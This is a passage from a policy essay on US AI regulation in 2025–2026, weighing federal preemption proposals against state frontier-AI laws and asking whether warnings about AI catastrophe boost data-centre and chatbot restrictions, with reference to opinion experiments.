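The critics also gave little reason to think that a New York law would crowd out a federal one. It might even have made a federal law more likely, because companies that dislike dealing with several states have more reason to accept a federal standard. Gounardes and Bores both said they would prefer one, and Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

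Waiting carried another risk. On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor David Rubenstein told Ball and Rozenshtein that AI laws would become harder to pass as more people joined the debate. Three states have since passed one, so he was too pessimistic about whether laws would pass, but New York's experience suggests that a wider debate can weaken them. The interests that had ignored Bores's drafts were fully engaged by the autumn, and the bill lost its strongest provisions.

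In 2026 Congress began to consider a serious federal bill, the kind of law Frazier had wanted. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most capable models, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

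## Federal preemption, 2025–2026: what state laws would be traded for

In June 2025, while New York's legislature was passing the RAISE Act, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with almost nothing offered in return. A year later, two House members proposed national safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on a smaller set of state laws. By December 2026, the leading federal bills would have let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. At each stage, people who wanted protection from AI catastrophes had to decide whether to accept the current offer or hold out for a better one.

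Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. A preempting law is worth the good its own rules do, minus the good the overridden state laws would have done, including any that states would have passed while the preemption lasted. Companies make the same comparison in terms of cost, so a company may welcome a fairly strict federal law if it expects the states to pass something more expensive.

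Preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A ceiling would give developers 15 days everywhere, while a floor would still require them to report to New York within 72 hours.

### What Congress and the White House offered

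| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (May 2025) | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Executive order (December 2025) | None directly; threatened lawsuits and loss of funds | No new federal safety law |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Laws on developers' liability, among others | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
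| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, incident reports, licensed auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus a federal power to suspend dangerous models |

The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, while allowing laws that made AI easier to use. A critical paper on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the moratorium covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, including driverless vehicles and financial risk models. Supporters shortened it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove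 it from the bill.

That autumn, President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce backed another attempt to pause state AI rules, possibly as part of the annual defence bill, S&P Global (2025) reported. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order had a Justice Department team contest state AI laws and made states with "onerous" rules ineligible for some federal broadband money. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this pressured the states without offering them a trade. The Office of Sen. Chris Murphy later announced a Democratic bill to repeal the order.

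On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), it would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits, overridden state laws on their liability and created no new regulator. The technology industry praised the framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers in the states with the leading AI laws criticised it.

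On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the first offer with substantial safety rules, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and left state rules on the use of AI in place. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) called this a compromise on both the scope and the length of preemption. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

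On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules protecting minors would survive. The bill cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

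### What each side expected without a deal

Supporters of preemption compared these offers with fifty states each writing their own rules. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warned Congress of "growing regulatory fragmentation" (*AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors made a milder version of the argument. Trahan said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that developers would get "a single, clear national standard to build on".

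Concern about conflicting state laws is reasonable for laws on uses of AI, since states disagree about hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes. It is less so for laws on frontier developers, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. The June draft would have overridden these three similar laws and left most of the varied ones alone. Businesses seeking relief from use-based regulation would therefore have gained less than warnings about fifty rulebooks suggested, and safety advocates would have lost the state laws most clearly aimed at catastrophes.

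Safety groups expected the states to keep passing laws and Congress to keep stalling. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would make the federal standard a maximum rather than a minimum while the technology was changing fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought the June draft failed that test, partly because states had done more on child safety and consumer protection.

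Steinhauser's test is a good starting point because it compares the federal law with the state laws it would replace. But the answer depends on which state laws count. Someone who cares only about catastrophes might accept a trade that a child-safety group would reject. The test also has to include state laws that do not exist yet. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge many state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

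Both sides also tried to change what would happen without a deal. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans from frontier developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. In Connecticut a technology trade group asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Industry loses little by turning down a federal deal if states can't pass laws, but the deal becomes more attractive to industry and less necessary for safety groups if they can.

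### Can a weak law be as bad as none?

Some critics objected to trading state laws for a weak federal law before Congress had offered such a trade. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times against the moratorium and in favour of federal transparency rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, replied in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that a weak federal law could be "as harmful as no regulation itself". They feared a law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more.

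A weak federal law that sets a ceiling on state regulation leaves the public worse off than no federal law if it adds few protections and removes many. If Congress does nothing, the states remain free to act.

Brennan and colleagues also argue that a weak law makes an industry look properly regulated, which takes pressure off legislators. This crowding out could also happen under a floor. Their example is facial recognition. In 2019, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to supporting mild rules, and Washington state later passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that made audits optional. Many advocates had wanted to ban police use. The example makes it plausible that companies support weak laws to head off strong ones, but Brennan and colleagues do not show that a ban would have passed in Washington without the weaker law. After California passed its weak frontier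 law, New York and Illinois passed somewhat stronger ones, so crowding out has not been strong enough to stop other states.

### The $600 billion estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of state AI laws comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) explains the two parts of the calculation.

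The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener took a finding that AI tools make their users 15 per cent more productive, and assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption among professional-services firms by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent gain on about $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years. The $39 billion is proportional to the assumed 20 per cent.

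The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Researchers at Penn Wharton had forecast that AI would make the US economy 1.5 per cent larger by 2035, or about $660 billion a year. Wagener added up the gains for each year through 2035 and multiplied the total by 17.3 per cent, the share of the economy that the federal government usually collects. He counted all of that revenue as a result of preemption.

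This is correct only if the US economy would gain nothing from AI without preemption. Wagener argued that state laws would push most of AI's benefits beyond the ten-year period, which would still leave some within it. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium and while states were passing AI laws. Wagener doesn't say that the forecasters assumed Congress would override those laws. The forecast may therefore be closer to the gains expected without preemption than to the gains preemption would add.

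The extra tax would be $56 billion if state laws would have cost the country a tenth of AI's gains, and under $6 billion if they would have cost a hundredth. Wagener gave no evidence for choosing between such figures, though he listed plausible ways for state laws to cause delay, such as legal risk and the work of adapting products to each state.

Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had estimated the saving at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because Wagener used a different forecast of AI's benefits and a different way of adding them up, not because he had new evidence on the effect of state laws.

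He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, fewer than one in eight. He expected each state to pass two or three a year, each conflicting with some other state's law, until AI adoption slowed "to a crawl". The frontier laws have not followed this pattern. The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws might prevent, and it assumes a much broader preemption than the June draft offered. Under that draft, a Texas consulting firm that uses AI tools would still have faced the state rules on using them.

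### Was it a mistake to turn down the June draft?

The June draft would have improved on the state laws in several ways, and Bullock thought the greatest was the power to make detailed rules. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write rules for them. Bullock expected auditors to compete to be the least troublesome. The draft would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, license auditors and set minimum requirements for audits. The department could also have set minimum standards for safety plans. Bullock noted that Elon Musk's company xAI satisfies California's law with only a bare outline of how it handles risks.

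Like Ball and Rozenshtein, he thought serious regulation of AI would have to be federal. He added that federal expertise takes a long time to build, so starting early matters. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

It also had weaknesses. Its 15-day deadline for incident reports was five times as long as New York's and Illinois's. It protected employees who reported violations of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. It also did not make clear what a company would have to do if an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

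The preemption clause was the main difficulty. Bullock thought that giving up only the three state frontier laws in exchange for these federal rules would be a very reasonable compromise, but he doubted that courts would read the clause so narrowly. He cited a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court struck it down because federal law forbade states to regulate slaughterhouses, and the ban in effect did so. A state rule on chatbots might likewise be struck down if a company could comply only by training its model differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly also override Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination act. Above all, it would block state laws that might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

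An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on those future laws. Suppose a strong law is worth 1.0 a year, as before, the existing state laws 0.5, and the draft's federal duties 0.8. The example covers only the three years of preemption.

- Accepting the draft gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.
- If refusing it leads to no federal law, and the states add nothing, the total is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- If refusing it leads to the same federal duties a year later with floor preemption, and the states add nothing, the total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1.

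If states would not strengthen their laws, accepting the draft is better no matter how likely the floor version is, because a floor is useful only if some state wants to go above it. But if states would strengthen their laws after the first year, adding 0.3 a year, refusing is worth 2.1 without a federal law and 2.7 with the floor version. Refusing is then better if the floor version has more than a 50% chance of passing. If the draft would also override other useful state laws worth 0.1 a year, accepting is worth only 2.1, and refusing is at least as good even if Congress never acts.

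By June, California and New York had frontier laws, and Illinois's legislature had just passed one. Senior officials had begun to take AI risks seriously in April. Congressional elections were five months away, and the president's party usually loses seats in them. These facts, all known at the time, made stronger state laws and a better federal offer more likely than they had been a year earlier. Nobody in June could have counted on OpenAI's disclosure in July of the break-in at Hugging Face, which had begun during a test, or on the researcher's resignation from Anthropic that brought the risk of extinction into the news in September.

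Endorsing the draft as written would therefore probably have been a mistake, even for someone who cared only about catastrophes, unless that person expected little more from the states. But nobody had to accept or reject it as written, because the sponsors had published it for comment and Trahan's office had indicated that it might fix the problems with audits and whistleblowers. Bullock opposed the draft but asked its authors to narrow the preemption and its critics to help. That response suited the circumstances better than an endorsement or a flat refusal.

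Some House Democrats came closer to refusing outright. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the co-chairs of their commission on AI, including Representative Ted Lieu, as saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Seven weeks later the sponsors published a bill with narrower preemption, faster incident reports and an emergency power. The narrower preemption addressed the critics' complaint, but the emergency power may have been prompted more by the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier.

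### The price of waiting

Refusing an offer has a downside even if a better one comes later. Bullock argued that a new law was urgent because without one the executive branch would deal with dangerous models case by case. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Even if the decision was right, officials had to improvise it from powers meant for other purposes, and the company had no proper chance to contest it.

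The executive branch has continued to act without Congress. A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. This makes waiting for a federal law less dangerous for now, since companies face some outside checks in the meantime. But this administration or the next could drop such a programme unilaterally.

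Turning down the June draft has done little harm so far, because Congress was not close to passing it. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none had reached the House floor and that Obernolte found the process "frustratingly slow". Even if Congress had passed the draft in June, developers would have had a year before they needed to retain an auditor. The harm would be much greater if Congress still has not passed a law by 2028.

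### How the baseline moved in the autumn

On 16 September, safety and consumer groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for mandatory government standards, independent audits and a federal floor. They wrote that Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and the reaction showed how much expectations had changed.

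Much like the FRONTIER Act, the Anthropic draft would override the three state frontier laws and leave child-safety laws alone. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker. Evaluators would certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's judgement and would have to consider the harm to the developer and users. States could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and the department could never set safety standards. Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

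Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved after the government forced it to withdraw a model in June. That does not justify stopping states from acting or letting only Congress strengthen the rules. Hashim objected mainly to the timing. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft written before the summer's incidents, when AI safety mattered less in politics, and he thought stronger state laws were now imminent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation with independent testing and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

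The November elections then improved the prospects of those who wanted more than a ceiling. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56-seat Senate majority. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, concluded that states may move faster than Congress. Without a federal deal, industry now faced more states that were likely to pass strict laws.

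Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post, asked companies whether they wanted the federal government or fifty states to write the rules, and said he would reject a federal ceiling on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. On the same day, Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs describes as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

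The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Summary by its sponsor | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Disclosure and audits, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or public use |
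| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stricter state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Republican sponsors | None confirmed | None | One |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and let CAISI limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Their main criticism is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, most would apply from December 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, state laws would continue in the meantime.

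As of early December 2026, none of these federal bills had become law, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois still stood. Connecticut also has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks, according to Tam's *United States*.

### What a floor costs its supporters

Floor preemption makes a federal law more valuable to safety groups, but it may also make the law harder to pass. A company that has to meet the strictest state rule anyway gains little from a federal minimum. The sponsors of the 2009 climate bill offered to remove regulators' powers because industry would not otherwise accept an emissions cap. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. By December he had not joined Trahan's revised bill, though the two were still talking.

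A floor has some Republican support, because many Republicans also want their states to keep their powers. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, praised it for leaving room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But the new majority would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, and then either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he dismissed the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

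So a safety group may have to choose again between a ceiling that can pass and a floor that probably can't. Suppose the federal duties are worth 0.8 a year and state laws would be worth 0.6, including 0.1 from a modest improvement. A ceiling then adds 0.2. A floor adds 0.3 because it keeps the states' improvement, so the ceiling is better to support if it is more than one and a half times as likely to pass as the floor. But if the states would improve their laws by 0.3 a year, a ceiling adds nothing, and even a small chance of a floor is worth more.

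## Data-centre and chatbot restrictions: do warnings about catastrophe feed them?

While Congress argued over rules for the most capable models, the AI restrictions that drew the most public support dealt with electricity, water, children and jobs. Few of them would do much to prevent a catastrophe. If warnings about catastrophe helped them advance, an effect called feeding, anyone who thinks these restrictions are harmful has to count that harm against the warnings.

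### The popular restrictions

| Measure | What it does | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Cap size or power use, pause construction or ban it | Residents and local governments | Nearly 600 passed by December 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Would halt construction nationwide until Congress passes a broad AI law | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Introduced in March 2026 |
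| GUARD Act | Would ban companion chatbots for under-18s | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Senate committee approved it 22–0 in April 2026 |
| New York chatbot law | Bans 12 chatbot features for under-18s | New York legislators | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Would make listed companies report jobs lost and gained through AI | Hawley, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine | Introduced |

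A data centre houses the computers on which companies train and run AI models. According to Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*, one count of local measures on data centres rose from 28 in December 2025 to nearly 600 a year later. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, calls this the largest wave of these votes on record.

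Many of the limits are milder than a ban. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that several apply only to sites using more than 25 megawatts, or only for a set period, such as 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six outright bans. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Even a 25-megawatt cap would shut out the sites where developers train their largest models, but a developer can often build in the next county.

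Developers could not avoid the federal bill by moving to another state. It would stop all new construction and upgrading of data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation" that expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That legislation would have to ensure that AI products are safe and that the public shares the wealth they create. Safety here includes privacy, civil rights and public health, according to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*.

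The GUARD Act covers chatbots that simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages, and could face criminal fines of $250,000 per offence if their products drew children into sexual conversations or pushed them towards self-harm. The bill originally required age checks for AI systems generally, but a Senate committee narrowed it before advancing it, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In June its House sponsor was still seeking a House committee vote, The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* reports. Two months later a Senate committee advanced four other child-safety proposals, setting up a clash with a package that the House had passed and several senators called "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

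States moved faster. New York's law forbids chatbots to flatter children, claim to have human emotions or encourage secrecy. It applies to any AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers general assistants as well as companion chatbots, and it does not define flattery (The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*). In September, California passed a law that requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children and submit to an independent audit. A year earlier, the state had dropped independent audits from SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risks.

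Rules on jobs have made less progress. The jobs bill in the table would only require quarterly reports to the Labor Department. Hawley also wants to ban driverless vehicles to protect truck drivers, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes nearly all of these federal bills. Yet it thought that only three AI bills then before Congress had a strong chance of passing: the GUARD Act and two on deepfakes. It also thought that none of the three would seriously hinder the development of language models. It objected to the GUARD Act mainly because age checks could tie every conversation with a chatbot to a verified identity. That is a real harm, but a much smaller one than people usually have in mind when they fear that alarm about AI will produce ruinous laws.

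### How advocacy could make things worse

The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* is mainly about laws that legislators pass for reasons other than extinction. Suppose campaigners who fear extinction talk to legislators only about biological weapons and jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. The legislators pass rules on both, and companies spend billions of dollars complying but keep building more powerful models. When the campaigners return to ask for limits on those models, the legislators think they have already dealt with the problem, and may wonder why nobody mentioned extinction the first time.

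The post recommends explaining the danger of extinction openly from the start. It therefore mainly criticises campaigns that play down catastrophe, although people sometimes cite it as an argument against warning the public at all. The author later added two notes saying that these views had changed.

In the discussion under the post, the author argued that everyone would soon die unless governments stopped the development of generally capable AI, and that a couple of extra months would not change that. A commenter defended modest rules with invented numbers. If there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will improve gradually, and modest rules would avert disaster half the time in that case and never otherwise, they work 40 per cent of the time. Demanding everything at once might work only 5 per cent of the time, however AI develops. This calculation assumes that modest rules don't reduce the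 chance of stronger ones, but the author had argued in the post that they do.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, contains four very short stories about regulation going wrong. A safety researcher worried about a model's unexplored abilities has to spend her time fixing its trouble recognising faces with tattoos, because that is on the regulator's checklist. A small team can't get permission to use computers for a harmless study of how models work, while defence contractors get permission easily. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI companies, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety. A licensing rule wipes out freely available models and leaves three giant companies in control of the economy. 1a3orn didn't expect all four patterns, but strongly expected more than one if heavy regulation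 passed.

The United States has passed no restrictions as heavy as those in the stories, so the stories remain mostly untested, but parts of them are recognisable. Staff at AI companies now have to work out what New York means by flattery, and some of them might otherwise be testing for dangerous abilities. The National Law Review expects local limits to raise the value of existing data centres, because new ones will be harder to build. That would favour companies that already have computing power. The moratorium bill addresses the third story by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws, but this would work only while those countries depended on American chips.

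### Was regulation coming anyway?

In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed that society would ignore the danger. He pointed to Biden's executive order, the British government's AI safety summit, the scientists' statement on extinction and the hearings in Congress. He thought rapid progress in language models had prompted these more than campaigners' efforts had. He expected substantial rules by default, because governments usually regulate frightening new technologies. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

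Barnett feared hasty, badly designed rules more than a lack of rules. His example was the 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the person did nothing else wrong. Some people blame that law for discouraging cryptography research. He therefore favoured careful work on the content of laws over broad public campaigns.

He was right that the public would start paying attention. However, the rules that have come most easily concern things people can see in their own towns and homes. The targeted laws took more effort: California needed two attempts, and Congress still has not passed a law on catastrophes. None of the three state frontier laws prescribes a test for deception. The forecast has about eight years left, and the bills now before Congress make it look more likely than it did in 2025.

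If Barnett was right about what would happen by default, warnings about catastrophe can do little to promote the popular restrictions, just as they could do little to promote the EU's high-risk rules. Campaigners would also make the most difference where there would be the least regulation without them, which so far has been on laws about catastrophe.

### What experiments show about opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Their three experiments are also relevant to whether warnings about catastrophe feed data-centre and chatbot restrictions, because that effect would show up as a rise in concern about present harms.

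They recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

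The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives their effect on views of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, corrected for the number of tests.

| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
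|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| June | Can AI cause them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Can AI cause them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | How likely are they? | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | How serious would they be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

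Six of the seven changes are increases, as we would expect if feeding occurs, but only the February one is clearly more than chance. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that the February question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. When they repeated it in June, the effect was smaller and no longer reliable. So the experiments are consistent with a small feeding effect or none, and they make a large effect on individual readers unlikely.

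*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the finding, argues that one fear about AI usually strengthens another. If so, safety advocates aren't distracting people from other concerns about AI, but they should expect their warnings about catastrophe to add some support for data-centre and chatbot restrictions.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, describes a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the others are relative to it, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people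 would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, reports a similar ranking from a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction ranked last in every demographic group, according to the summary *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Brodeur reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulation, whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

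These results suggest that opponents of data centres and chatbots don't much need warnings about extinction. The essay gives a real-world example. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against one data centre near a small Pennsylvania town, and the project collapsed.

But none of these experiments directly tests whether warnings about catastrophe feed these restrictions. A direct test would show people a warning about extinction and then ask whether they support a data-centre ban or a chatbot law. Hoes and Gilardi included questions on AI policy in their May experiment, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risks. All the experiments also measure members of the public shortly after they read something, whereas warnings might feed restrictions mainly through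 a few legislators, journalists and donors who pay attention for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly notes, on distraction, that evidence about individuals leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

### What voters were worried about

In an August 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap, 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. The National Law Review found that the November measures reflected concerns about power demand, the size of buildings, tax incentives and residents' say in decisions. In *Draining water and straining grids*, written for the environmental group Greenpeace, Rebbani bases the case against data centres on water, electricity costs, pollution and land. These reasons would exist even if nobody had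 warned that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Other polls are harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues cite a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, we can't tell voters worried about extinction from those worried about their electricity bills.

Duffy, Simperl and Cohen (2026), in *AI and the future of work*, found that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with a 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei also warns about catastrophes, so the same person can spread both fears. But people's agreement with the forecast doesn't show that it changed their minds.

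In most cases, the timing is evidence against the idea that warnings about catastrophe feed these restrictions. The number of community groups organising against data centres more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April and before that summer's incidents made catastrophe a leading news story. By the middle of the year there were more than 800 such groups. Senators had already introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect the following month. By contrast, the Asilomar scientists themselves put laboratory accidents in the newspapers.

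### Who was behind the GUARD Act and the moratorium

Bereaved parents did the most to advance the GUARD Act. Megan Garcia told senators that a chatbot had groomed her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, before he killed himself. Matthew and Maria Raine testified about their son Adam, who died at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* attributes the unanimous vote to such testimony and quotes Hawley on the industry's "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign" against the bill. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation praised the vote. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked senators to reject the bill because collecting identity documents poses privacy and speech risks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised similar concerns.

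Neither Newsmax nor Fox News names an AI safety group as supporting or opposing the bill. The simplest reading is that safety groups left it alone, though one may have lobbied quietly, and neither outlet traces the money behind the campaign. The bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, also wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make frontier developers submit their models to the Energy Department before release. Adam Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act on frontier models, is the lead co-sponsor of another bill on children and chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). For these senators, work on present harms has not replaced work on catastrophes, which is some evidence against the fear expressed in the forum post.

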